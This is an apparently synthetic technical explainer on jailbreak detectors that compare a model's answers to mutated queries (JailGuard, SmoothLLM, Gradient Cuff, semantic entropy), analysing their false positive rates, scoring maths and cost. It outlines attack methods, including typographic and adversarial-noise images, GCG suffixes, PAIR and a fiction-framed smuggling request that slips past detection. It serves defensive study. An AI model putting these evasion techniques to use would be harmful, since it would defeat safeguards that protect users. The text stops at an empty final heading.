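# False positives and inference cost of jailbreak detectors that compare a model's answers to mutated queries

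## How these detectors work and how they can fail

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Jailbreak detectors try to recognise these inputs so that the operator can block them. One kind relies only on the model's answers. It makes several slightly altered copies of an input, sends each to the model as a separate query, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. This method needs no access to the model's weights or internal activations, so an operator can use it even with a model available only through a paid interface.

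### Jailbreaks that use images

Attackers can use images as well as text against models that read both. Safety training is commonly strongest for text, as Jain, Arık and Thakur note in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), so a model may answer a request it would refuse in writing when part of that request is an image. The defence paper *DefenSee* (2025) divides image jailbreaks into structure-based attacks, which put meaningful content into the image, and perturbation-based attacks, which make calculated changes to its pixels.

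In a typographic attack, which is structure-based, the attacker removes the phrase that makes a question recognizably harmful and renders it as lettering in an image. The written prompt refers to the image in place of that phrase, so it contains nothing alarming by itself. In tests for the benchmark *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), typographic images raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, by more than 30% on average compared with the same questions sent without an image.

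An attacker creates adversarial noise by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary photograph step by step until the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker usually chooses the adjustments using the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. The resulting image contains no readable message and looks almost unchanged to a person. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) demonstrated the technique and studied such images as universal jailbreaks, meaning that one image works with many different harmful requests.

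*StructBreak* (2026) reports that typographic attacks succeed much less often on frontier models such as GPT-5, which read text in images better and have targeted defences. It also reports that noise attacks are often sensitive to routine image processing such as compression. Mutation-based detectors exploit this sensitivity.

### The fragility premise

These detectors are based on the premise that attacks are fragile and harmless inputs are sturdy. An attacker finds a working input through a long search or an elaborate template, and a small change can spoil it. If a detector alters an attack in several ways, some copies should still work while others draw a refusal or an unrelated reply, so the answers should differ. By contrast, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the model should describe each altered copy in much the same way.

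Early evidence for the first half came from text. *SmoothLLM* (2023) examined adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that an optimisation program called GCG appends to a harmful request. Inserting 10% more characters into a suffix, or overwriting a continuous 10% of it, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna still succeeded as more characters were changed. The success rate fell exponentially but did not reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, one of their fitted curves starts at about 21% with no characters changed, falls to about 10% at ten characters and levels off near 4%. PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary prose until the target complies, needed more changes for the same reduction.

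A detector that looks for disagreement can catch an attack that survives only some of the mutations, because the answers then mix successes and failures. It misses an attack that survives every mutation, because the answers are all harmful and all alike. Attacks that depend on meaning are likely to survive this way, since a few stray characters or a slight blur leave the meaning intact. The detector also assumes that harmless queries get consistent answers. This assumption is arguably even weaker, because an open-ended question can draw a different answer every time without any attack.

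### From input to verdict

JailGuard applies this premise to both text and images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first described it in the preprint *JAILGUARD* (2023), and *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* published the final version in December 2025. The detector sits in front of the model and takes each input through a fixed sequence of steps.

JailGuard first makes N altered copies of the input, called variants, with N set to 8 by default. It has ten operations for altering images and eight for text, called mutators, and its default policy picks one at random for each variant. For images, it picks Gaussian blur (45% of the time), rotation by a random angle (34%) or posterization, which reduces the number of colour levels (21%). For text, it inserts mask markers into about half the variants, most densely in the sentences whose words recur most often in the prompt,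 because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat their instructions. It inserts stray punctuation into the remaining variants or machine-translates them into another language and back.

JailGuard then sends all eight variants to the model. It computes a divergence score for each pair of answers, using word embeddings and a distance between probability distributions, and compares each score with a threshold, θ, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. If any pair's score reaches the threshold, JailGuard flags the input and the operator can block it; otherwise the model answers the input. In Zhang and colleagues' three worked examples of attacks, a prompt injection scored 1.12, a text jailbreak 0.22 and a noise image 0.05, all above their thresholds.

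JailGuard needs only one sufficiently divergent pair of answers to flag an input, so a single odd answer out of eight can be enough. This helps catch sturdy attacks, where perhaps only one variant fails, but it also makes false positives on harmless inputs more likely. JailGuard also flags any input whose answers are all refusals, whatever the score, because when every variant of an attack fails, the model refuses eight times in similar words and the divergence is low.

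Some attacks still get through. In one that Zhang and colleagues describe, the user asks, on behalf of a fiction writer, how a character might carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The request is close to the boundary of what the model refuses, and the model tends to answer it as it would a harmless question.

### The test data

Zhang and colleagues tested the text version on 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 as the model. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks and half were prompt injections, which insert an instruction that diverts the model from its assigned task and need not ask for anything harmful. They tested the image version on 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs, with MiniGPT-4, an open image-and-text model. Two hundred of the image attacks used adversarial noise and the other 200 were typographic.

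The dataset includes only attacks that succeeded against these two models. Each candidate text jailbreak needed the top score on a five-point scale of policy violation, and two of the researchers then checked it by hand. Only two of the 300 prompts from one attack method, DeepInception, passed. Excluding attacks that a model already refuses is sensible because they do no damage, but it ties the test set closely to these two models.

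Both models are old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, and *MM-SafetyBench* listed MiniGPT-4 among "recently released" models in November 2023.

The harmless inputs may also be unrepresentative. The text prompts come from public instruction datasets, and the images come from the training data of LLaVA and of MiniGPT-4 itself. A model may well answer more consistently on material from its own training set than on what users upload, in which case the image test would understate false alarms.

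### Reading the results

Papers on these detectors often report four measures. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are in the data. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC summarises performance across all settings of θ, while the other three measures describe a detector at one setting.

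On images, Zhang and colleagues report 82.90% accuracy (the share of all inputs classified correctly), 74.00% precision and 88.25% recall. They do not state the FPR, but it follows from the other figures. A recall of 88.25% on 400 attacks means 353 caught. If those 353 make up 74% of everything flagged, JailGuard flagged 477 inputs in all, and the remaining 124 were harmless. That is 124 out of 600, an FPR of 20.7%. In general,

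FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (number of attacks / number of harmless inputs).

The same conversion for the text results (86.14% accuracy, 80.58% precision and 86.10% recall) gives 830 false alarms among 6,000 harmless prompts, or 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues indirectly confirm this figure by reporting that 86.17% of harmless text prompts passed.

The table below applies the conversion to some of their other results. ECSO prompts the image-and-text model itself to judge whether an input is harmful. SmoothLLM, the defence from the 2023 paper on suffixes, also sends altered copies, but it checks the answers for refusal phrases and takes a majority vote. The table shows its most accurate version, which swaps characters. "Greyscale only" is JailGuard with a single mutator that randomly removes colour.

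| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed | Accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, images | 353 | 47 | 124 | 476 | 82.9% | 20.7% |
| JailGuard, images, greyscale only | 307 | 93 | 96 | 504 | 81.1% | 16.0% |
| ECSO, images | 136 | 264 | 29 | 571 | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| JailGuard, text | 3,444 | 556 | 830 | 5,170 | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM (swap), text | 1,799 | 2,201 | 366 | 5,634 | 74.3% | 6.1% |

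JailGuard's accuracy is 12 points higher than ECSO's. It caught 217 more attacks but also flagged 95 more harmless inputs. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, weighted by the mix of attacks and harmless inputs in the test set. Here 40% of the inputs are attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 60%.

Few deployed systems face traffic of that kind. If 1% of inputs were attacks and JailGuard's image TPR and FPR stayed the same, then out of 10,000 inputs it would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and flag 2,046 of the 9,900 harmless inputs. Precision would fall from 74% to about 4%. Accuracy would still be 79%, barely lower than the published figure, but a detector that flagged nothing would reach 99%. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond AUROC* that even a modest FPR can be a serious problem when most inputs are harmless.

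Tuning a detector for accuracy can increase its false positives, as the greyscale row shows. Zhang and colleagues chose the default mixture of mutators because it classified best on their data. It catches 46 more attacks than greyscale alone, but it also flags 28 more harmless inputs. Their error analysis suggests that this happens because different mutators can produce very different variants of a harmless input, which makes the model's answers diverge. The mixture made most of its mistakes on inputs that its mutators classified correctly when used singly.

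Another reason to treat the headline figures as optimistic is that Zhang and colleagues used 70% of the data to choose θ and the mixture of mutators, then reported results on the whole dataset, including that 70%.

AUROC does not depend on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs, but it averages over all false positive rates, including rates that no operator would tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUROC that missed most attacks of a given type at a low FPR. A poor AUROC is still a bad sign. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) re-ran JailGuard and found an AUROC close to chance on two of three benchmarks, while *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) generally found higher average AUROCs for detectors that use a model's internals.

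At the published settings, JailGuard blocks about one in five harmless image inputs and one in seven harmless text prompts. It also sends eight extra queries for every input before the model starts answering the user. Where attacks are rare, nearly all of those queries are spent checking harmless inputs.

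## Scoring differences between answers with embeddings and distribution distances

A language model rarely words a long answer the same way twice, so a detector that compared answers letter by letter would flag nearly everything. It needs a score that stays low when only the wording changes and rises when, for example, the model refuses one query and complies with the others. JailGuard calculates its score from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Image-and-text models also answer in text, so JailGuard uses the same calculation for image inputs and changes only the threshold θ.

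### From answers to a divergence score

JailGuard first reduces each answer to a single vector. Zhang and colleagues look up the words of answer i in en_core_web_md, an English model from the software library spaCy, and average their vectors to get V_i. JailGuard then compares every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

S_ij = (V_i · V_j) / (‖V_i‖ ‖V_j‖)

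The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With N answers, the values form an N × N matrix S, with 1s down the diagonal because every answer is identical to itself.

Next, JailGuard divides each row by its sum, so that the entries add up to 1:

Q_i(k) = S_ik / (S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_iN)

Row Q_i is a profile of answer i, showing how its similarity is spread over all the answers, itself included. JailGuard compares these profiles with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

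D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) ln( Q_i(k) / Q_j(k) )

D_ij is zero when the two profiles are identical and grows as they become more different. It usually differs from D_ji, so JailGuard computes both and compares every entry of the matrix D with θ.

Q_i(k) is a rescaled similarity, not the probability that the model gives answer k, although each row looks like a probability distribution. D therefore measures how differently two answers relate to the whole set, not how uncertain the model is about what to answer. The formula also requires every similarity to be positive, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Similarities between averaged vectors of ordinary English text nearly always meet that condition.

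### A worked example

Suppose that JailGuard sends four variants and three of the answers are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.98 to one another. The fourth is a refusal, with a similarity of 0.70 to each of the others. The matrix S is then:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 3.66 |
| Answer 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 3.66 |
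| Answer 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 3.66 |
| Answer 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.10 |

Dividing by the row sums gives Q_1 = (0.273, 0.268, 0.268, 0.191) and Q_4 = (0.226, 0.226, 0.226, 0.323). The divergence of row 4 from row 1 is

D_41 = 0.226 ln(0.226/0.273) + 2 × 0.226 ln(0.226/0.268) + 0.323 ln(0.323/0.191) ≈ −0.043 − 0.077 + 0.169 = 0.049.

In the other direction, D_14 is about 0.043, and the divergences among the first three answers are about 0.0001. The largest entry is 0.049, above the text threshold of 0.02, so JailGuard flags the input. If the fourth answer had a similarity of 0.80 to the others, the largest entry would be about 0.018 and the input would pass. The verdict changes at a similarity of roughly 0.79.

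The same formulas give some less obvious results when the answers disagree in other patterns:

| Pattern among four answers | Largest D | Verdict at θ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Three alike, one at 0.80 to the rest | 0.018 | Pass |
| Three alike, one at 0.70 to the rest | 0.049 | Flag |
| Two pairs, 0.98 within a pair and 0.70 across | 0.060 | Flag |
| All four at 0.80 to one another | 0.013 | Pass |
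| All four at 0.70 to one another | 0.035 | Flag |

A set of four answers that all differ scores lower than a set in which three agree and one differs, because when every answer is equally unlike the others, their similarity profiles are all nearly flat and so resemble each other. This can change the verdict at JailGuard's default of eight variants. Eight answers with a similarity of 0.70 to one another score 0.018 and pass, but seven matching answers and one with a similarity of 0.70 to them score 0.029 and are flagged.

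The score therefore responds most to answers that split into groups or contain an outlier, as the answers to a fragile attack often do. Harmless questions whose answers scatter evenly are slightly less likely to be flagged, but they still cause false positives.

### Other embeddings and another distance

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of embedding affects JailGuard's accuracy by running its eight text mutators, one at a time, on 1,000 samples from their text dataset. Average accuracy was 81.70% with en_core_web_md, 81.90% with en_core_web_lg (a larger model from the same library), and 80.20% with BERT, which represents each word in the context of its sentence. They kept en_core_web_md, the smallest model, because the others need more memory and time.

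JailGuard averages over the words of the answer in all three cases compared, so the similar results do not show how it would perform with an embedding trained to represent whole sentences or with a score based on meaning.

They also tried replacing the KL divergence with the mean squared error (MSE) between rows of the original similarity matrix:

MSE_ij = (1/N) Σ_k (S_ik − S_jk)²

Mean squared error (MSE) is simpler than KL divergence, since it needs neither rescaling nor logarithms. On 1,000 text samples, its average accuracy was 78.20%, against 80.40% for KL. Harmless inputs and attacks had similar MSE values, so accuracy depended heavily on the threshold, and one fitted to the development data could work poorly on new inputs.

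In the worked example, the refusal at 0.70 gives an MSE of 0.084, which is below the MSE threshold of 0.1, so the input would pass under MSE even though KL flags it.

Neither comparison is strong evidence by itself for choosing one embedding or distance over another. JailGuard's standard configuration averaged 81.70% in the embedding test and 80.40% in the distance test, presumably because the random samples differed. That 1.3-point gap is almost as large as the 1.5-point gap between en_core_web_md and BERT, and more than half the 2.2-point gap between KL and MSE. An operator short of computing power could reasonably choose MSE, but would have to tune its threshold more carefully.

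### What averaged embeddings get wrong

A divergence score can be high even when the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about whether Antarctica is at the North Pole or the South Pole. Over 70% of the variants got the reply that it is at the South Pole. A few got a longer reply that also explained where the Arctic is, and the divergence reached 0.11, more than five times the threshold. The longer replies contain different words in different proportions, which changes the average.

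Format can have the same effect. If one variant gets a single sentence and another gets a bulleted list with examples, the extra words increase the distance between the averages even when both answers make the same point. The detector's mutations can cause such changes, for instance when machine translation turns a casual question into a formal one.

The opposite error is also possible, because the average hardly moves when a single word reverses the meaning. Adding "not" to a 100-word answer shifts its average by 1/101 of the distance between the old average and the vector for "not". Replacing one name or number with another also has a small effect. Word order has no effect if each word has a fixed vector, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

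In very short answers, swapping one word can move the average a long way, since one word makes up half of a two-word answer. This may partly explain why the prompt injection in Zhang and colleagues' worked examples, which targets a system that classifies messages as spam or not spam, scored as high as 1.12.

The most important distinction for catching jailbreaks is between complying and refusing. A refusal often repeats the request's vocabulary and may discuss the topic at length, so its embedding can be close to that of a harmful answer. In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) tested how well similarity scores make this distinction. They collected 161 harmful prompts, labelled by hand whether each attack succeeded, and altered the prompts by inserting, replacing or reordering text at six strengths from 1% to 25%.

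For each set of ten answers, Sleem and colleagues calculated every answer's average similarity to the other nine and kept the highest average. With cosine similarity between embeddings, the scores for successful and unsuccessful attacks overlapped heavily. They overlapped much less with NegBLEURT, a trained model that compares two texts and is sensitive to negation. Some overlap remained, particularly when the alterations were strong, and Sleem and colleagues concluded that NegBLEURT was not reliable enough to use alone.

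Their test uses the highest average similarity, so a lone outlier hardly affects the result, whereas it can decide JailGuard's verdict. If nine answers match at 0.98 and one has a similarity of 0.70 to the rest, the highest average is still about 0.95. All 161 prompts are also harmful, so the experiment supports a negation-aware score for telling successful attacks from failed ones but provides no estimate of how many harmless inputs such a score would flag.

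### Grouping answers by meaning

One alternative is to group the answers by meaning and measure how they spread over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when a model receives the same question again.

Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They compare the answers in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?", even though "Paris" alone entails nothing. To check entailment, they gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They also tried DeBERTa, a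 smaller model trained for this task.

The score is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

In the version that needs only the text of the answers, p_c is the share of answers in group c. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities that the model assigned to them, which requires access to those probabilities. The two performed similarly in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. For eight answers, the text-only version gives:

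| Groups among eight answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All eight mean the same | 0 |
| Seven and one | 0.38 |
| Five and three | 0.66 |
| Four and four | 0.69 |
| All eight mean different things | 2.08 |

If five variants of an attack produce equivalent instructions and three produce equivalent refusals, the entropy is −(0.625 ln 0.625 + 0.375 ln 0.375) = 0.66. Eight paraphrases of one fact score zero, however much their wording differs. Grouping answers by meaning would therefore remove many of the false positives caused by wording alone.

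Semantic entropy worked well for its original purpose, predicting wrong answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed from exact wordings. Most of those answers were about a sentence long. The method is harder to apply to longer answers, because two of them can agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had to break each text into factual claims, generate questions about each claim and sample new answers. A jailbreak that asks for detailed instructions is also likely to produce a long answer.

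Two-way entailment can also be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. A strict check might likewise treat the longer Antarctica reply as a different answer, because it adds a claim about the Arctic that the short replies do not entail.

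The table of entropies also shows that a harmless request can score higher than an attack. An attack that fails on one of eight variants scores 0.38 if the other seven answers are equivalent, and more if they differ. A harmless request for creative suggestions may produce eight different answers and score 2.08. Any threshold low enough to catch an attack scoring 0.38 would also flag that request. Semantic entropy can remove differences in wording, but it cannot distinguish differences in content caused by an attack from those caused by an open-ended question.

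Grouping answers by entailment also adds computation after the model has answered. Farquhar and colleagues' method compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions. For eight answers, that takes 14 entailment checks if they all agree and up to 56 if they all differ. JailGuard's score needs only arithmetic on word vectors at this stage.

Some later work reduces this computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces the entailment checks with sentence embeddings and groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. This is fast, but it brings back the problem of deciding agreement from embeddings and adds a second threshold to tune.

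### Contradiction scores and model judges

Other hallucination detectors check one main answer against several other samples. *SAC3* (2023) describes the usual score as running from 0, when the samples support the answer, to 1, when they disagree with it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of the answer against 20 samples and compares several ways of measuring support.

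One of their measures matches each sentence of the main answer with the most similar sentence in each sample. This avoids part of the length problem, since the order of the sentences does not matter and additional sentences in a sample do no harm. Another uses a classifier trained to recognise entailment and contradiction:

score = (1/N) Σ_n exp(z_c) / ( exp(z_c) + exp(z_e) )

Here z_c and z_e are the classifier's raw outputs for contradiction and entailment when it compares the sentence with sample n. The formula leaves out the classifier's third output, "neutral".

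Omitting the neutral class matters if an operator adapts the score to jailbreaks. "I can't help with that" and a list of instructions are very different answers, but neither logically contradicts the other. The classifier would probably favour "neutral", and the score would depend on which of the other two outputs happened to be larger. Two-way entailment handles this case better because a refusal and a list of instructions do not entail each other, so they end up in separate groups.

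A language model can also score agreement directly. Manakul and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence and a sample and asked whether the sample supported the sentence. They counted "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and any other output as 0.5, then averaged over the samples. GPT-3 output "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, though less capable models failed at the task.

Unlike a fixed formula, a judge can follow instructions, such as to ignore length and style and report only whether one answer refuses while another complies. But it requires more model calls. Checking a ten-sentence answer against the answers to eight variants takes 80 calls in Manakul and colleagues' format, and comparing the eight whole answers with each other in pairs takes 28. An operator could put all eight answers into one prompt and make a single call, but the judge would then have to process a much longer text and compare eight answers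 at once.

In attack detection, the judge may refuse to assess the answers, which is less likely when the answers are biographies. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to classify answers as complying with a request or refusing it. Even with a detailed system prompt, it declined to classify answers from successful attacks 33 times out of 50, and they abandoned the method. A judge that scores agreement between answers would have to read the same kind of material. If the operator scored its refusals as 0.5, following Manakul and colleagues' rule, many successful attacks would get the same middling score whatever the answers contained. Newer or specialised judges may refuse less often, but an operator should measure the refusal rate before relying on one.

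### Tests of meaning-based scores on attacks

Semantic entropy performed poorly in its most direct test as a jailbreak detector. *The Consistency Confound* tested it with Llama and Qwen models on two collections of harmful prompts, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. AI agents designed, ran and wrote up the study with limited human help, as part of an experiment in automated research that Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. *The Consistency Confound* passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

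Semantic entropy missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts. Simpler measures of consistency did better, and the results changed sharply with the settings. The paper attributes 73–97% of the misses to refusals. The model declined in almost the same words each time, so the answers formed one group and the entropy was low.

A mutation-based detector using the same score would do better than those figures suggest. JailGuard's separate rule for unanimous refusals would catch many of those misses. The agents also sampled answers by repeating the same prompt, which measures only the model's randomness. Mutating the prompt may break an attack that gives steady results when repeated unchanged.

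The agents also used a simplified implementation that grouped answers by their embeddings instead of by two-way entailment. A reviewer criticised the study for testing only this variant. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using semantic entropy alone to detect harmful prompts, but weak evidence about replacing JailGuard's KL score with entailment-based groups. Like Sleem and colleagues' comparison, it used only text prompts.

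Rubenbauer and colleagues measure uncertainty without comparing answers, because they consider that semantic entropy requires too much computation. They use the probabilities that a model assigns to the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of one answer, giving more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning. They found higher uncertainty for jailbreak prompts than for harmless prompts or plainly harmful ones.

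*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains small classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing text. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) adapts this approach to jailbreaks and produces a score from a single run, before the model writes its first token. These single-pass detectors don't need extra queries, but the probes need access to hidden states, and Rubenbauer and colleagues' score needs token probabilities, which not every paid interface provides.

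## Scoring answers by whether the model refuses

A detector can record only whether the model refuses each variant, without using embeddings. Let r_i be 1 if the model refuses variant i and 0 if it answers. The detector sums r_i over the N variants to count the refusals, and flags the input when the count is high enough. The score does not depend on the length, format or wording of the answers, so a harmless question that gets eight differently worded answers, none of them refusals, scores zero.

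The operator has to decide how many refusals are enough to flag an input. The table gives the chance of flagging an input with eight variants, assuming the model refuses each variant independently with the same probability.

| Chance that the model refuses a variant | Flag at one refusal | Flag at four | Flag only at eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 0.5% | <0.1% |
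| 30% | 94.2% | 19.4% | <0.1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 63.7% | 0.4% |
| 80% | >99.9% | 99.0% | 16.8% |

An attack that fails on only 30% of variants usually gets past a detector that requires four refusals to flag an input. Requiring only one refusal would nearly always catch the attack, but it would also block about 15% of harmless inputs if the model refuses each of their variants 2% of the time.

### SmoothLLM's majority vote

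SmoothLLM, which predates JailGuard by two months, flags at half. After altering some characters in each copy and collecting the answers, it takes a vote:

V = 1 if (1/N) Σ_j JB(y_j) > γ, and 0 otherwise.

JB(y_j) is 1 if answer y_j is a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and the threshold γ is normally 1/2. SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote V. Many implementations of JB look for refusal phrases and count every other answer as a jailbreak, including ordinary answers to harmless questions. In those implementations, V = 1 means only that the model mostly complied. To use SmoothLLM as a detector, Zhang and colleagues flagged an input when the returned answer contained a refusal phrase.

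*SmoothLLM* reports that swapping characters in more than six copies of a prompt kept the success rate of GCG suffixes below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. On Vicuna and GPT-4, the defense only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that writes fluent prose.

The user also gets an answer to an altered prompt, and that answer may be worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the character changes with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. A detector such as JailGuard avoids the problem because the model answers the original input once it passes the check.

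*SmoothLLM* also describes a stricter vote with γ = (N − 1)/N. V is then 1 only if all N answers are jailbreaks, so a single refusal makes V 0. When V is 0, this version returns the model's answer to the original prompt, which restored performance on an instruction-following benchmark. As described, it would also return the answer to an attack that failed on only one copy. An operator who uses this threshold for detection should instead block the input when V is 0.

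### Gradient Cuff's refusal loss

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, also count refusals, but they measure how quickly the refusal rate changes when the input changes slightly. They define the refusal loss of a query x as the probability that the model does not refuse it:

φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of a refusal. To estimate it, they send the same query n times and count the answers that contain a refusal phrase:

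f(x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i Y_i.

Y_i is 1 if answer i is a refusal and 0 otherwise. (The Gradient Cuff paper writes n as N, and its JB function returns 1 for a refusal, the opposite of SmoothLLM's.) Gradient Cuff rejects the query immediately if f(x) is below 0.5, which means more than half the answers were refusals.

Queries that pass go to a second test. Gradient Cuff adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token in the query, estimates the refusal loss again, and repeats this for P different vectors. It combines the changes into an estimated gradient:

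g(x) = Σ_i [ ( f(e(x) ⊕ μu_i) − f(e(x)) ) / μ ] u_i.

Here e(x) is the query's token embeddings, u_i is the i-th random vector, ⊕ adds a vector to every token embedding, and μ sets the size of the change (0.02 in the main experiments). If the model always answers the original query but refuses four times in ten after one of these changes, f falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the bracket equals −20. If f stays the same, the bracket equals zero. Gradient Cuff flags the query when the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold, which is chosen on harmless queries to give a target FPR.

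The full procedure needs n answers to the original query and n to each of the P altered ones:

q = n(P + 1).

With n = P = 10, Gradient Cuff makes 110 queries to the model per prompt, nearly 14 times JailGuard's eight, although a prompt rejected at the first step needs only ten. It also needs access to the model's embedding layer, so operators who reach the model through an ordinary paid API cannot use it.

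Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack and 100 harmless queries. In calculating their rates, they counted an input as caught if either the defence or the model refused it.

| Method | Llama 2 TPR | Llama 2 FPR | Vicuna TPR | Vicuna FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff, first step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Gradient Cuff, both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| SmoothLLM with 110 copies | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0.0% |

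Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no defence, so repeating the query unchanged added only about six percentage points. Most of the improvement came from altering the query. Using extra queries for more random vectors also helped much more than using them for more repeats.

SmoothLLM caught none of the attacks on Vicuna from AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and Gradient Cuff caught 49%. Gradient Cuff caught 69.4% of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna, but 35.6% when PAIR could use the defence's rejections to adapt its prompts.

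### Later tests of both methods

Other researchers report less favourable results. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested SmoothLLM on six open models. Its AUROC against AutoDAN ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. Against Cipher, which gets the model to converse in code, it was between 0.50 and 0.55 on five models and 0.91 on the sixth. The low Cipher scores may be partly because an English phrase list would not recognise a refusal written in code.

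Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, a different group from JailGuard's, compared both methods on ten attacks. Average AUROCs were:

| Model | Gradient Cuff | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.647 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.432 | 0.814 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.600 | 0.537 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Neither method is reliably better, and most of these averages are not far above chance.

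The paper's results for SmoothLLM are hard to reconcile, however. In a separate test on GCG attacks, SmoothLLM caught 95% of attacks at an FPR of 6%. Any detector that does this has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89 on the same data, yet its AUROC in the main comparison was only 0.55 against GCG on Llama 2. The tests used different harmless prompts, and the main comparison included some that resemble harmful requests. This may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large for an operator to rely on either number without repeating the test.

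### Why JailGuard needs a rule for unanimous refusals

Besides comparing its KL score with θ, JailGuard flags unanimous refusals. In terms of refusal labels, it flags an input if

max D_ij ≥ θ, or r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N = N.

Suppose that the model refuses all eight variants in nearly the same words, with a similarity of 0.98 between every pair of answers. Each row of the similarity matrix then adds up to 7.86, and the largest divergence is

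(1/7.86 − 0.98/7.86) × ln(1/0.98) ≈ 0.00005.

This is about 400 times smaller than the text threshold of 0.02, and identical refusals would give exactly zero. Without the extra rule, JailGuard would treat the input as harmless and send the original to the model, even though the original may be the only version of the attack that works.

The rule does not trigger if the phrase list misses even one refusal. If seven answers contain "I'm sorry" and the eighth declines in words not on the list, the rule counts only seven refusals. If the eighth answer is still similar enough to the others to keep the divergence below θ, the detector misses the attack.

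The rule can also create false positives. A user who describes a painful symptom may get eight answers that express sympathy and then give useful advice. If all eight contain "I'm sorry", JailGuard flags the input even though the answers agree and none is a refusal.

### Divergence against refusal votes

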